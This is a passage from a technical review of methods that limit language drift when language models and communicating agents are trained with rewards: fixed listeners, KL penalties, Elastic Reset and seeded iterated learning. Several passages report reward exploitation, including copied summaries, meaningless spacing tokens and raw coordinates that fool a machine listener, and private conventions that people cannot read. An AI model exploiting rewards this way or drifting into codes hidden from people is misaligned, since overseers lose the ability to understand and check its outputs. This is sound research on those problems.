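Averaging several listeners only works if they have different faults. Networks can share a way of interpreting captions that people don't, even when they have never trained together. In *Communication breakdown* (Dessì, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2022), an off-the-shelf captioner described one of ten nearly identical video frames, and a separate retrieval network had to find it. The network succeeded 27.9% of the time with the machine captions and 17.4% with captions that people had written specifically to tell the frames apart. The machine captions looked like plain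 English but were often vague or inaccurate. On a subset of frames chosen so that the network would be right half the time, people given the machine captions were right 12.8% of the time, barely better than the 10% expected from guessing.

No drift occurred here, because neither network trained on the task. But both used CLIP to process images, which may have given them something in common that people don't have. Lazaridou and colleagues' speakers and listeners, including the fixed listener, also started from a shared image network, so the fixed listener is a less independent check than it seems.

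### Separating what to say from how to say it

Lazaridou and colleagues describe reranking as a division of labour. The captioner generates English sentences, and the reranker learns from the reward which one to use in a given situation. Because the two have separate weights, training on the reward can't damage the captioner's grammar.

The reranker can only choose from the sentences the captioner samples. If 5% of the captioner's sentences would distinguish the target, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 independent samples will do so. The chance falls to 18% if only 1% would, and to 2% if only 0.1% would. Clip-art scenes suit this method because they contain only a few characters and objects. Lazaridou and colleagues expect poor results with a general language model such as GPT-2, because the reward doesn't affect which sentences the model samples, so they may have little to do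 with the situation.

Cogswell and colleagues avoid this limit by putting a planner in front of a frozen speaker network to choose an intention before the speaker generates a sentence. The intention consists of 128 symbols, each with four possible values, so the planner can prompt for a question that the speaker would rarely have produced otherwise.

Without seeing the pictures, people compared this method's questions with those of an ordinary fine-tuned network. They found this method's question more understandable 49% of the time, the ordinary network's 18% of the time, and the two equally understandable the rest of the time. This method's questions were about as understandable as questions generated before any training on the game.

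One of the researchers' control experiments suggests that the language survived partly because the game didn't require it to change much. They trained a network on the game but had a copy that hadn't been trained on it choose all the questions. Averaged over several versions of the game, success still rose from 72% to 78%, compared with 81% for the full method. So about two-thirds of the full method's improvement came from learning to use the answers over several rounds, and the rest came from asking better questions.

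In another control, Cogswell and colleagues let the speaker network learn from the game as well. Success and perplexity hardly changed, but the researchers judged the questions somewhat less understandable, a difference that the fluency score again did not reflect.

Neither form of separation rules out pragmatic drift. A planner can still choose a clear question for its private meaning, just as the reranker could choose "Mike has a hat". Cogswell and colleagues' answering network was frozen, so it at least couldn't learn a new convention.

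### Tests with large vision-language models

More recent experiments have used larger pretrained models and a frozen listener, and they show more clearly how reward training can help human listeners. In *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, Wright and Suhr (2026) trained Molmo-7B, a model that reads images and text, to describe a marked object in a photograph. A frozen copy of Molmo tried to point to the object from the description, and the speaker was rewarded when it succeeded. The training also included a small KL penalty. People found the right object 75.2% of the time before training and 86.0% after. The descriptions became slightly longer, from 15.4 words to 18.1.

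The 2020 captioner, by contrast, served people worse after fine-tuning than before. Molmo started with much better English, and the design of the game also gave it an advantage. It could see the whole photograph, including the objects that a listener might confuse with the target, so it could learn which details would set the target apart.

Other rewards in the same study had worse effects. One gave the speaker credit for each word that moved the listener's guess closer to the object, and descriptions shrank to about four words. With a different machine listener, Qwen2.5-VL, success rose from 45.7% to 52.1%, but with people it fell from 75.2% to 73.9%. More than half of the descriptions contained double spaces, sometimes in the middle of a word. Wright and Suhr suspect that these meaningless extra tokens gave the listener more chances to find the object. People heard the descriptions through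 a speech synthesiser, which had trouble with the split words, so the audio may explain some of the drop.

Another reward, meant to credit only the words up to the listener's first correct guess, produced descriptions of about two words. Success with Qwen stayed about the same, but success with people fell to 66.8%. In just under 1% of cases, the speaker sent only the object's coordinates, which Molmo can read but people can't.

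These habits are cruder than the hat convention, but they show that testing with a new machine listener can't replace testing with people. Qwen came from a different developer and had no part in the training, but its scores still didn't reveal the problem. Wright and Suhr had more success by making the training listener more human. They taught it to predict where people look in a picture while they hear a description. The best speaker trained with this listener reached 80.0% accuracy with people, using 9.5 words on average. It was less accurate than the speaker rewarded for success alone, but its descriptions were about half as long.

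A convention that goes beyond the words' literal meaning can even help people if they see it develop. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) kept the listener fixed and trained a speaker, based on Google's Gemma-3-12B, for games in which the same four pictures recur. The speaker produced four descriptions of each picture, and training favoured the shortest one that the listener understood. In games with people, messages about photographs became 41% shorter from the first round to the last, while success rose by about 15%.

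Rewarding success alone didn't produce this behaviour: the speaker was accurate, but its messages became 7% longer over a game. When the preference for short messages was added, Vaduguru and colleagues saw the speaker start with a full description and then drop details that didn't help tell the pictures apart. In a game with several pictures of kites, for instance, it stopped mentioning kites.

A person who saw only the last message might have been as confused as the people who read "Mike has a hat". But the speaker's weights did not change during these games, and the convention depended only on earlier messages that the listener had also read. Lazaridou and colleagues' agents formed their convention during training, and the people who later replaced the listener had no record of it.

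## KL penalties and periodic resets: keeping a model near its starting point

KL anchoring works with any task because it compares an agent only with its own pretrained version, whereas fixed listeners and image-retrieval networks each suit a particular kind of game. The trainer keeps a frozen copy of the pretrained model and lowers the reward as the learning model's probabilities move away from the copy's. This became the standard way to limit drift in chatbots, though many recent training methods for reasoning models weaken or omit it.

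### The objective and its optimum

Call the pretrained model π_0 and the model in training π. In a given situation, each assigns a probability to every possible message *m*, which earns a reward r(*m*). Training maximises

J(π) = E[r(*m*)] − β KL(π || π_0),

where E is the average over messages drawn from π. The coefficient β sets how much reward must compensate for each unit of divergence. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

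*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof of which π is best. Define

π*(*m*) = π_0(*m*) exp(r(*m*)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(*m*) = β [log π*(*m*) − log π_0(*m*) + log Z].

When this replaces r(*m*) in the objective, the log π_0 term cancels the one in the KL divergence, leaving

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π || π*).

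The first term doesn't depend on π. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum.

The sender in the translation game that wrote "punk" for "child" makes a convenient example. Suppose the pretrained sender, about to name a child, gives "child" a probability of 0.98 and "punk" 0.02. If "punk" earns Δ more reward than "child", the odds at the optimum are

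π*(punk) / π*(child) = (0.02/0.98) exp(Δ/β) = exp(Δ/β) / 49.

"Punk" becomes the more likely word only if Δ exceeds β ln 49, or about 3.9β. The table shows the result for Δ = 1, the case where the receiver always succeeds with "punk" and never with "child".

| β | Probability of "punk" at the optimum |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 13% |
| 0.25 | 53% |
| 0.1 | 99.8% |

If both words work equally well, Δ is zero and "child" keeps its 98%, however small β is. The penalty therefore breaks the tie between English and a relabelled code in favour of the words the pretrained model prefers. But once a receiver understands only "punk", a weak penalty won't bring "child" back.

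### From melodies to chatbots

In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) took the idea from control theory and applied it to networks that generate melodies and molecules. Earlier methods trained a network by imitation, then let reward training overwrite what it had learned. Jaques and colleagues kept a fixed copy of the imitation-trained network and penalised the network being trained for diverging from it, while rewarding melodies that followed rules of music theory. Listeners preferred the resulting melodies to the original network's.

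The researchers also tried adding only log π_0 to the reward, which favours likely sequences. The optimal policy then produces the single best sequence every time. The full KL penalty also includes the term −log π, which rewards variety.

Havrylov and Titov added a KL penalty to the picture game in 2017. The penalty measured the sender's divergence from a language model trained on captions, because there was no pretrained sender to stay close to. With 128 pictures to choose from, the penalty cut the success rate from 95.65% to 52.51%, the same rate that a receiver reached with human captions. They call this method "a weak form of grounding", because words can still change their meanings.

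Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) extended the penalty to open-ended conversation in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*. They trained chatbots on a fixed set of 14,232 exchanges with people. The reward combined signs that the person was enjoying the chat, such as laughter and cheerful replies, with a bonus for asking questions.

A chatbot trained without the KL penalty asked a question every turn and filled the whole 30-token limit, producing phrases like "where did you say to me?". People rated its fluency at 2.36 out of 7, compared with 3.24 for a similar chatbot trained with the penalty. The chatbots trained with the penalty drew more positive reactions than the pretrained one, but their quality ratings were no better. The researchers attribute this lack of improvement to the incomplete reward.

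In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) then used the penalty with a reward learned from human choices. Labellers picked the best of four continuations of a story, a network learned to predict their choices, and GPT-2 was trained to raise that network's scores. The penalty kept GPT-2 close to the kind of text on which those scores were reliable. It also kept the stories coherent and on topic, which the reward did not cover because the labellers judged only style.

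The researchers often set a target divergence and adjusted β to reach it, instead of fixing β. β rose by up to 2% per update when the divergence exceeded the target and dropped when it fell short. For "positive and happy" continuations, the target was 10 nats over 24 tokens. At that divergence, a typical continuation from the trained model was about 22,000 times as likely under that model as under the original, or about 1.5 times as likely per token. After training on 5,000 human comparisons, people preferred the trained model's continuations to the original's 88% of the time.

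A model can exploit a reward while still writing fluent text. When Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 to summarise news articles, 98% of the sentences in its summaries were copied from the article. Labellers preferred these summaries to human-written ones, probably because copied sentences are quick to check.

### The penalty as Bayesian inference

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the formula for π* as Bayes' rule, with the pretrained model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence, and π* as the posterior. In the "punk" example, the prior odds are 1 to 49, and a reward advantage of Δ multiplies them by exp(Δ/β), so the reward counts as strong evidence when β is small.

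Without the prior, the optimal policy produces only the highest-scoring messages. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and stress that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. They credit the success of KL-penalised reward training to the penalty rather than to reward maximisation. Reward training without the penalty degrades the text, whereas some methods that fit a target distribution without maximising a reward work about as well as KL-penalised training. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account gives little guidance on choosing β.

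The Bayesian interpretation fits a chatbot with a frozen reward model better than self-play. In a sender-receiver game, the reward for sending "punk" depends on how the receiver currently understands it, and the receiver is learning from the sender's messages. The evidence therefore changes during training, and so does the posterior the sender is supposed to approach.

### Private meanings that cost little or nothing

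The penalty depends only on the sender's probabilities, so the receiver can change how it interprets messages without being penalized. Suppose that in the two-button game of Jacob and colleagues, the instructor starts by sending the right instruction only 20% of the time, and the penalty is strong enough to keep it there. The executor, which starts by pressing the named button 70% of the time, still learns from the reward. Its probability of pressing the named button changes at a rate of θ_I − ½ = −0.3, where θ_I is the instructor's probability of sending the right instruction, so after about 2.3 units of time it always presses the other button. Success rises from 38% to 80%, while the KL penalty stays at zero.

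A penalty on the executor's own choices would resist this change. The pretrained model already had the instructor's bad habit, so a penalty on the messages just preserves it.

Conventions built from ordinary sentences also require little change from the speaker. Suppose Mike wears a yellow hat in one scene and a blue hat in the other. The pretrained speaker says "Mike has a hat" 60% of the time for the yellow hat and 30% of the time for the blue one. Otherwise, it says a sentence about Jenny's ball. Both sentences are true of both scenes, so a person can only guess which scene the speaker is describing. A listener that takes the hat sentence to mean yellow and the ball sentence to mean blue is right 65% of the time, even though the speaker hasn't changed.

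If the speaker then shifts its habits to 90% and 10%, success rises to 90%. The shift adds an average of 0.17 nats to the KL term, while replacing "child" with "punk" adds about 3.9. With a reward of 1 for each success, β would have to be about 1.5 for the penalty to outweigh the benefit of the hat convention, but a β of 0.26 is enough to favour "child" over "punk" when Δ = 1. This may help explain why the KL-penalised speaker of Lazaridou and colleagues wrote more normal English but was still harder for people to understand than the original captioner.

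### Elastic Reset

A KL penalty changes the objective. Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset*, instead move the model back at intervals. Their method keeps the current weights θ, the pretrained weights θ_0, and a moving average θ̄ that starts as a copy of θ_0. It works as follows:

1. After every training step, the average moves slightly towards the current model: θ̄ ← ηθ̄ + (1 − η)θ, with η set to 0.99 or 0.995.
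2. After a fixed number of steps, the current model takes on the weights of the average.
3. The average then takes on the pretrained weights, and training continues.

Versions with a value function, a separate estimate of future reward, keep it through the reset. The researchers reset the model to the average because returning directly to θ_0 can erase much of what the model has learned about the task. They also reset the average because it drifts too, though more slowly.

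The published settings make it hard to tell how far back the first reset takes the model. With η = 0.99, the pretrained weights make up only about 0.004% of the average after 1,000 steps, and in the translation game the resets came 23,000 steps apart. The first reset should therefore return the model to an average of its last few hundred versions, and the second, which resets the average to θ_0, should make little difference by the next reset. Yet in an experiment with film reviews, using both resets worked better than using only the first. The average may have updated less often than the paper describes.

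Noukhovitch and colleagues first tested the method on the French-English-German game, using larger networks than Lee and colleagues had used. Each score below is an average over five runs of 50,000 steps.

| Training of the French-to-English agent | German BLEU (task) | English BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None (frozen) | 30.8 | 36.3 |
| Reward only | 33.2 | 29.6 |
| Reward and imitation of human translations | 32.2 | 35.2 |
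| Reward and KL penalty | 33.2 | 30.8 |
| Elastic Reset | 32.9 | 36.3 |

Elastic Reset kept almost all of the improvement in German without lowering the English score. At the first reset, the English score recovered sharply and the German score dipped. German then recovered within 5,000 steps, while English stayed above its earlier low. The final scores somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the second reset came only 4,000 steps before the end. But at every German score Elastic Reset reached during training, its English score was the highest of the methods compared.

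However, this was a weak test of KL anchoring. The penalty compared messages with a language model trained on English TED talks instead of the pretrained translator, so it couldn't measure whether the English matched the French. A penalty based on the translator might have done much better.

The other two experiments did use the model's own starting point. In the first, GPT-2 completed IMDB film reviews, and a classifier rewarded positive sentiment on a scale from 0 to 1. In the second, Meta's LLaMA-7B learned to answer technical questions, using a reward model trained on users' votes. The comparison method was PPO with a KL penalty, PPO being the standard reinforcement learning method for chatbots at the time. Perplexity on real text measured drift.

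| Model | Reward | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before training | 0.489 | 32.45 |
| GPT-2, PPO with KL penalty | 0.596 | 33.45 |
| GPT-2, Elastic Reset | 0.611 | 33.32 |
| LLaMA-7B before training | baseline | 4.43 |
| LLaMA-7B, PPO with KL penalty | +0.81 | 4.62 |
| LLaMA-7B, Elastic Reset | +0.96 | 4.57 |

The final GPT-2 scores are within each other's margins of error. Elastic Reset has a clearer advantage at equal drift, earning more reward than PPO at the same perplexity over the course of training. With no KL penalty, it did about as well as PPO did with its best penalty, though adding a very small one helped.

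With LLaMA-7B, Elastic Reset's KL divergence from the starting model was similar to PPO's or slightly higher at low rewards, and clearly lower at high ones. On a programming test, the model solved 11.0% of problems on the first try before training, 7.8% after PPO and 11.0% after Elastic Reset.

No humans rated these outputs, and Noukhovitch and colleagues warn that scoring a model with the reward it trained on can hide overfitting. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes a similar problem with KL penalties. At the same divergence from the starting model, training with a penalty can score higher on a learned reward model than stopping training early, without achieving a higher true reward.

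In self-play, resets have the same weakness as the KL penalty. If only the sender is reset, the receiver keeps its private interpretations, and further training can move the sender towards them again.

### Why reward training may stay close without a penalty

Reinforcement learning may limit divergence even without a penalty, according to *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025). The researchers fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small language model, on mathematics, science questions and tool use. They trained some versions to imitate supplied answers and others with a reward for correct answers and no KL term. At similar accuracy on the new task, the reward-trained versions lost much less of their performance on unrelated tests.

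Reward training uses the model's own samples, which are outputs to which the model already gives fairly high probability. If a model samples many answers and keeps only the correct ones, those answers have the same relative probabilities as before. Shenfeld and colleagues show that no other distribution of correct answers is closer to the model in KL divergence. They also prove that, under certain conditions, policy gradient training with a reward of 0 or 1 converges to the fully successful policy with the smallest KL(π || π_0). If "child" and "punk" both always succeed, this policy keeps the ratio of 49 to 1.

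To test the explanation, the researchers compared four training methods on the science questions. Two trained the model on its own samples, and two used answers from elsewhere. In each pair, one method also learned from wrong answers by making them less likely. Both methods that used the model's own samples kept it closer to its starting point, with or without learning from wrong answers.

This counts against one possible reason why the 2017 negotiating agents drifted and GPT-3.5 mostly didn't, which is that only the negotiating agents learned from failures. But the science task had no partner that could adapt.

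In a smaller experiment with handwritten digits, the researchers could calculate exactly which correct solution was closest to the starting model. A network trained to imitate this solution forgot even less than the one trained with reinforcement learning, so the advantage seems to come from staying close to the starting model rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

Most of the agents in the earlier sections also learned from their own samples, and many drifted badly. The theorem doesn't rule this out. It assumes a fixed reward, but a learning receiver keeps changing what earns a reward. It also assumes that perfect success is possible, and when it isn't, small differences can add up.

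For example, suppose the receiver understands "punk" 90% of the time and "child" 80% of the time. If the sender repeatedly imitates its own successful messages, each round multiplies the odds of "punk" by 9/8, and after 34 rounds "punk" is the likelier word. A KL penalty with β above 0.026 would prevent this, because the reward advantage of "punk" is only 0.1. Without a penalty, each step stays close to the current model, but nothing limits the total distance from the starting model.

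Shenfeld and colleagues measured lost skills and not changes in wording, and they note that the largest models may behave differently.

### Recipes that weaken or drop the penalty

Many reasoning models train with GRPO, a method that samples a group of answers to each question and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO with a KL penalty, adding it to the training loss instead of subtracting it from the reward. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) reports that where the penalty enters, how the trainer estimates it and how large its coefficient β is can all affect stability and performance on new kinds of problems.

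*DAPO* (2025), a widely used variant of GRPO, has no KL term. *UloRL* (2025), a method for training models to produce very long reasoning, also omits it, and *DeepTool* (2026) keeps the term in its formula but sets β to zero. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) adjusts the penalty by subject. Its developers found that a weak penalty, or none, can give better results in mathematics.

The usual reason for removing the KL penalty is that long reasoning may require a large change from the pretrained model. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarises the argument as a complaint that the penalty is too conservative. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) agrees that a fixed reference model can hold back progress but considers removing the penalty "often unwise", because the penalty helps prevent incoherent text. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*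 (2026) cites evidence that a well-designed penalty can improve reasoning and stability.

In theory, even a tiny KL penalty changes which policies are optimal. When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the optimum for a very small β is almost exactly the pretrained model with its wrong answers removed. The reasoning that leads to correct answers keeps its relative probabilities, so the wording stays close to the pretrained model's. When β is zero, any policy that always answers correctly is optimal, whatever language it reasons in. In practice, training stops well before the optimum, so a tiny penalty may have little effect.

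DAPO still limits how strongly an update can push each token's probability away from that of the model that generated the current batch. This limits the speed of change but not the total distance from the pretrained model. Some KL penalties do the same. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that GRPO collapsed without a penalty when rewards were rare, but those models were trained from scratch, and the penalty measured change from their own recent versions. This supports keeping a KL term for stability but doesn't show whether it would preserve English.

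*ARMOR* (2026) points out that even a penalty based on the pretrained model, KL(π || π_0), does little to stop a model from narrowing to a few patterns that the pretrained model already produces. Its experiments also replace the original reference model with the best model found so far. If that model's wording has drifted, the penalty then keeps later versions close to the drifted wording.

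## Seeded iterated learning: retraining each generation on its teacher's messages

KL penalties and periodic resets both hold a model near its pretrained version. Seeded iterated learning (SIL), which Lu and colleagues proposed in 2020, lets the sender keep changing, but only by imitating the messages of a copy of itself that has trained on the task. The idea comes from research on how human languages evolve.

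Iterated learning means learning from someone who learned the same way, as children learn a language from adults who learned it as children. Kirby (2001), in *Spontaneous evolution of linguistic structure*, simulated a chain of such learners. The learners were not rewarded for communicating or selected for speaking well, but their language still changed from an unstructured set of strings into a compositional one, in which the meaning of an expression depends on the meanings of its parts.

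Kirby, Griffiths and Smith (2014), in *Iterated learning and the evolution of language*, attribute this result to a learning bottleneck, in which each learner hears only a small part of the language. Suppose a language names 25 objects, which come in five shapes and five colours, and a learner hears ten of the names. If the names are unrelated, the other 15 disappear. If each name joins a shape word to a colour word, as few as five well-chosen names contain every word, and the learner can work out the rest. Over many generations, the parts of a language that learners can generalise survive. Irregular forms can survive too if people use them often. Kirby's simulation produced stable irregular forms when some meanings were more common than others and speakers preferred short strings.

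A bottleneck might therefore filter out drift, since a randomly repeated word follows no rule that a learner could pick up. But *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) summarises a proof that a chain of Bayesian learners converges to their prior, meaning the languages they expected before hearing any examples. The original language has no lasting influence, which is a problem if that language is English. In *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning*, Chazelle and Wang (2016) show that a chain can preserve its language if training sessions get slightly longer with each generation.

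### The training cycle

SIL begins with a pretrained sender and receiver, called the students. Each generation then goes through the same steps:

1. The trainer copies both students to make a teacher sender and a teacher receiver.
2. The teachers train together on the task for k₁ steps.
3. The teacher sender writes messages for the training situations, always taking the most probable next word. The student sender imitates these messages for k₂ steps.
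4. The student receiver trains on the task for k₂′ steps with the student sender frozen, so that it adjusts to the new messages.
5. The trainer discards the teachers, and the next generation starts from the students.

Seeded iterated learning (SIL) uses no human text after pretraining. In Kirby's simulation, the bottleneck was a small number of examples. Neural networks can memorise examples without generalising from them, so Lu and colleagues limit the number of imitation steps instead.

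The method is "seeded" because each student starts from the previous student's weights. Earlier work on invented codes started each learner from random weights, which here would give it no preference for English. Lu and colleagues also tried starting every student from the original pretrained model, but the task score soon stopped rising. Under Chazelle and Wang's theory, the imitation sessions should get longer, but Lu and colleagues didn't lengthen them because longer sessions risk overfitting. The theory also assumes ideal Bayesian learners, so it provides no guarantee for SIL.

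Discarding the teacher receiver may matter as much as the imitation, because it keeps the student sender from training with a receiver that has adapted to the drifting messages. A KL penalty or a reset applied only to the sender leaves that receiver in place. Lu and colleagues didn't test how much discarding the receiver contributes.

### A toy game with 3,125 objects

Lu and colleagues first tested SIL in a game where each object has five properties with five possible values each, which makes 3,125 objects. The sender describes an object in five words from a vocabulary of 25, and the receiver tries to reconstruct it. The agents learned the correct words from ten objects, then trained on the task with 30 others. The remaining objects were used for testing.

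After pretraining, the task score and the language score were both around 65%. With more than ten pretraining objects, the agents learned the correct language completely and did not drift. This fits the view that drift starts with words the agents know badly.

Plain reward training, supervised self-play and SIL all reached a perfect task score on the 30 training objects. On new objects, plain training and supervised self-play raised both the task score and the language score, but the task score ended higher, a sign of drift. The researchers tracked one property value for which the sender's most likely word after pretraining was the correct one, number 22 in the vocabulary. Word 21 gradually replaced it. SIL ended well ahead of the other two methods on both scores for new objects.

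A moderate k₁ worked best for every value of k₂ the researchers tried. If k₁ is small, imitation starts before the teacher has learned much about the task, and if it is large, the teacher's language has already drifted by the time it writes its messages. The imitation phase also has to be long enough for the student to pick up what the teacher learned.

### Results in the translation game

The French-English-German game of Lee and colleagues tested the method on real sentences. In each generation, the teachers trained on the task for 4,000 steps, the student sender trained by imitation for 200 steps, and the student receiver adjusted for 300 steps. The scores below are averages over five runs, taken when the German score was at its best.

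| Training | German BLEU (task) | English BLEU | NLL (lower is more fluent) | Image retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.68 | 29.39 | 2.49 | 21.9% |
| Receiver only | 22.02 | 29.39 | 2.49 | 21.9% |
| Reward only | 27.11 | 14.50 | 5.33 | 9.7% |
| Reward only, message length capped | 26.94 | 23.41 | 5.04 | 18.9% |
| Supervised self-play, α = 0.1 | 27.43 | 19.16 | 4.05 | 13.6% |
| Supervised self-play, α = 1 | 27.35 | 29.73 | 2.59 | 23.7% |
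| Supervised self-play, α = 5 | 24.64 | 30.84 | 2.51 | 23.5% |
| SIL | 28.29 | 29.40 | 2.15 | 21.7% |

Training on the reward alone raised the German score by about 11.3 points and sharply lowered the English score. Lu and colleagues report an English loss of 10.2 points in their text, but the scores in their table differ by 14.9. SIL raised the German score by 12.6 points, the most of any method, and left the English score unchanged.

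The researchers also tried a KL penalty, measured against a language model trained on photo captions. It did worse than plain reward training on both scores. They blame the penalty's entropy term, which encourages varied word choice. Without that term, the penalty beat plain reward training on both, but the agents still drifted more than with SIL. Like the Elastic Reset experiment, this one didn't test anchoring the sender to its own pretrained version.

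Lu and colleagues then asked 22 people to choose between pairs of English translations. They preferred SIL to the pretrained model 60% of the time when they could see the French original, but only 41% of the time when they saw just the English. They clearly preferred SIL to reward-only training in both conditions, but the researchers consider the ranking of SIL, supervised self-play and the pretrained model inconclusive.

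SIL's low NLL suggests that its English became more fluent than the pretrained model's, but the human judgements don't confirm this. The language model used to calculate the NLL was trained on photo captions, and the game also consists of captions. Some of the improvement may therefore be a change of style from TED talks to captions.

### Supervised self-play and its trade-off

Supervised self-play (S2P) mixes task training with imitation of human data. Lewis and colleagues did this with their negotiators in 2017. Gupta, Lowe and colleagues, in *Seeded self-play for language learning* (2019), made this a general method that alternates the two kinds of training. Lowe and colleagues named it S2P in 2020 and compared different training schedules.

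The method relies on the target language both agreeing with the human examples and letting agents earn a high reward. Many languages fit a small set of examples or let agents earn a high reward, but fewer do both.

Lowe and colleagues found that agents should imitate human examples before self-play. In one experiment, agents had to learn ten words for ten values of a single property, with human examples for only some of the words. When imitation came first, self-play gave the remaining words separate meanings. When self-play came first, the agents invented a working code, but later imitation corrected only the words in the examples. As a result, several words shared a meaning and the agents could no longer solve the task.

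However, self-play can fill gaps only by elimination. If one word is missing from the examples, it must have the one remaining meaning. If two are missing, either way of assigning the two meanings earns the full reward, so the agents may swap them.

In a picture game with English captions, alternating between imitation and self-play worked much better than imitating first and then training only on the task. Most rounds of self-play made the listener worse at understanding English, but the next round of imitation more than made up for the loss. With either 1,000 or 10,000 captions, the alternating agents did better than agents that had only imitated people. Freezing the speaker during self-play helped slightly, and Lowe and colleagues suspect that it reduced drift.

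In the translation game, Lu and colleagues applied both kinds of training at every step by minimising

L = L_task + α L_human,

where L_human is the cross-entropy on the human translations from pretraining. A small α lets the English drift. With α = 5, English BLEU ended above its starting point, but German fell 3.65 points short of SIL.

Lu and colleagues conclude that S2P has to trade one score against the other, while SIL does well on both. But at its best compromise, α = 1, S2P was less than a point behind SIL in German, slightly ahead in English and two points ahead in image retrieval. Unlike S2P, SIL doesn't need the human data after pretraining, which helps when the data are scarce or have little to do with the task. In the toy game, S2P's language score became unstable late in training, perhaps because the agents overfitted to their ten human examples.

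### Combining SIL with supervised self-play

Later in 2020, the same researchers trained both methods for longer in *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* and found a weakness in each. S2P's English score held up for about 150,000 steps and then suddenly collapsed, and this happened repeatedly. A larger α delayed or prevented the collapse but lowered the German score. The earlier table couldn't show a late collapse because it reported each method's scores at the point where its German score was highest.

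SIL scored much worse than S2P on RealNLL, which measures how improbable human translations are under the trained sender. SIL's sender wrote English that was likely by ordinary NLL, but it gave low probability to human translations of the same sentences.

A sender can do well on one measure and badly on the other by settling on a few safe phrasings. SIL may encourage this, because the student sees only the teacher's most probable message for each French sentence. S2P works against it by minimising the cross-entropy on human text. This is equivalent to minimising KL(human || agent), because the two differ only by the entropy of the human text, which training can't change. Sullivan and Koller use this direction of divergence to define language drift.

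The researchers combined SIL and S2P in supervised seeded iterated learning (SSIL), which keeps SIL's cycle but trains the teacher with the S2P loss. The student still imitates only the teacher's messages.

| Method | What the teacher learns from | What the student sender learns from |
|---|---|---|
| S2P | no separate teacher | task reward and human data |
| SIL | task reward | teacher's messages |
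| SSIL | task reward and human data | teacher's messages |

Over 200,000 steps and five runs, SSIL matched the German scores of the other two methods and avoided the late collapse. It ended with the highest English BLEU and the best ordinary NLL. Its RealNLL was better than SIL's but worse than S2P's, so adding human data to the teacher's training only partly solved that problem. A run took 24 hours with SSIL or S2P and 18 with SIL.

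The researchers suspect that S2P collapses because its two goals come into conflict, since the human data are TED talks while the task consists of captions. To test this, they measured the angle between the weight changes from the two losses. Early in training, the changes were roughly perpendicular, so neither undid the other. They began to point in opposite directions when the English score fell. SSIL showed no such trend.

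The timing doesn't establish that the conflict causes drift. If English broke down for some other reason, the same conflict would appear afterwards, because the human data would pull the sender back towards English while the task reward pulled it towards the new code. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know how the conflict would trigger drift.

They also tried adding human translations to the messages the student imitates, instead of to the teacher's training. The results were unstable and depended heavily on the ratio of the two, and the best version was still worse than SSIL. They suggest that mixing two styles of English makes it harder for the student to find regular patterns.

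### Why imitating a drifted teacher can help

Lu and colleagues use the learning bottleneck to explain why imitating the teacher in SIL preserves English, even though the teacher trains on the same reward that causes English to drift in plain training. In a short imitation phase, the student picks up regular patterns in the teacher's messages more easily than irregular ones, and much of the drift is irregular.

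They offer two pieces of evidence. The first is that in most generations, the student's messages after imitation had a lower NLL than the teacher's, although the student had learned only from the teacher's messages. This is the weaker evidence, because the student starts from weights that predate the teacher's drift, and 200 steps of imitation may move it only part of the way towards the teacher. Its English would then be better than the teacher's even if imitation filtered out nothing. The second is that SIL's final NLL is lower than the pretrained model's. This is more convincing, because a student that merely lagged behind a drifting teacher shouldn't improve on its starting point, but the improvement may partly reflect the caption style.

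In the toy game, very long imitation did no harm when the student learned from the teacher's most probable messages, but longer imitation lowered the language score when the student copied the teacher's full probability distribution. The researchers had expected very long imitation to hurt, since the student would eventually copy the teacher's drift as well.

This suggests that much of the filtering happens when the teacher writes its messages. Suppose a teacher has partly drifted and now gives "child" a probability of 55% and "punk" 45%. A student that copies the full distribution inherits the 45%, but one trained only on the teacher's top choice gets "child" every time, so the drift disappears. If the teacher trains a little longer and "punk" reaches 55%, that same student gets only "punk", and imitation makes the drift worse. This would also explain why k₁ must not be too large.

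Using the teacher's most probable messages removes occasional errors, but a bottleneck can't remove a frequent, consistent change. If the teacher swaps the meanings of "cup" and "key", its usage is still as regular as English. The student resists the swap only because its own weights still favour the English meanings.

Rare words seem to show this limit. Both SIL and S2P handled them badly, and each appears to have settled on its own filler word. In the translations Lu and colleagues published, the SIL sender wrote "two women looking at many houses in the data" and used forms of "data" where the human captions mention skiers, a lodge and a harness. The S2P sender used "kind" similarly, as in "a man doing the kind on a black barbecue". The pretrained model also got many of these words wrong, but its mistakes were more varied. Writing "data" for any unknown word is easy to imitate, so a bottleneck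 is unlikely to remove it.

The image-retrieval score, which stayed near 22% under SIL, is also consistent with this limit. SIL preserved the link between words and pictures but didn't strengthen it, because the imitation phase provides no signal about what a word should refer to. S2P, which kept using human translations, scored slightly higher.

SIL also leaves the sender about as prone to drift as it was before, even after many generations. When the researchers stopped the cycle after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and continued with ordinary task training, the English score immediately began to fall steeply while the German score kept rising.

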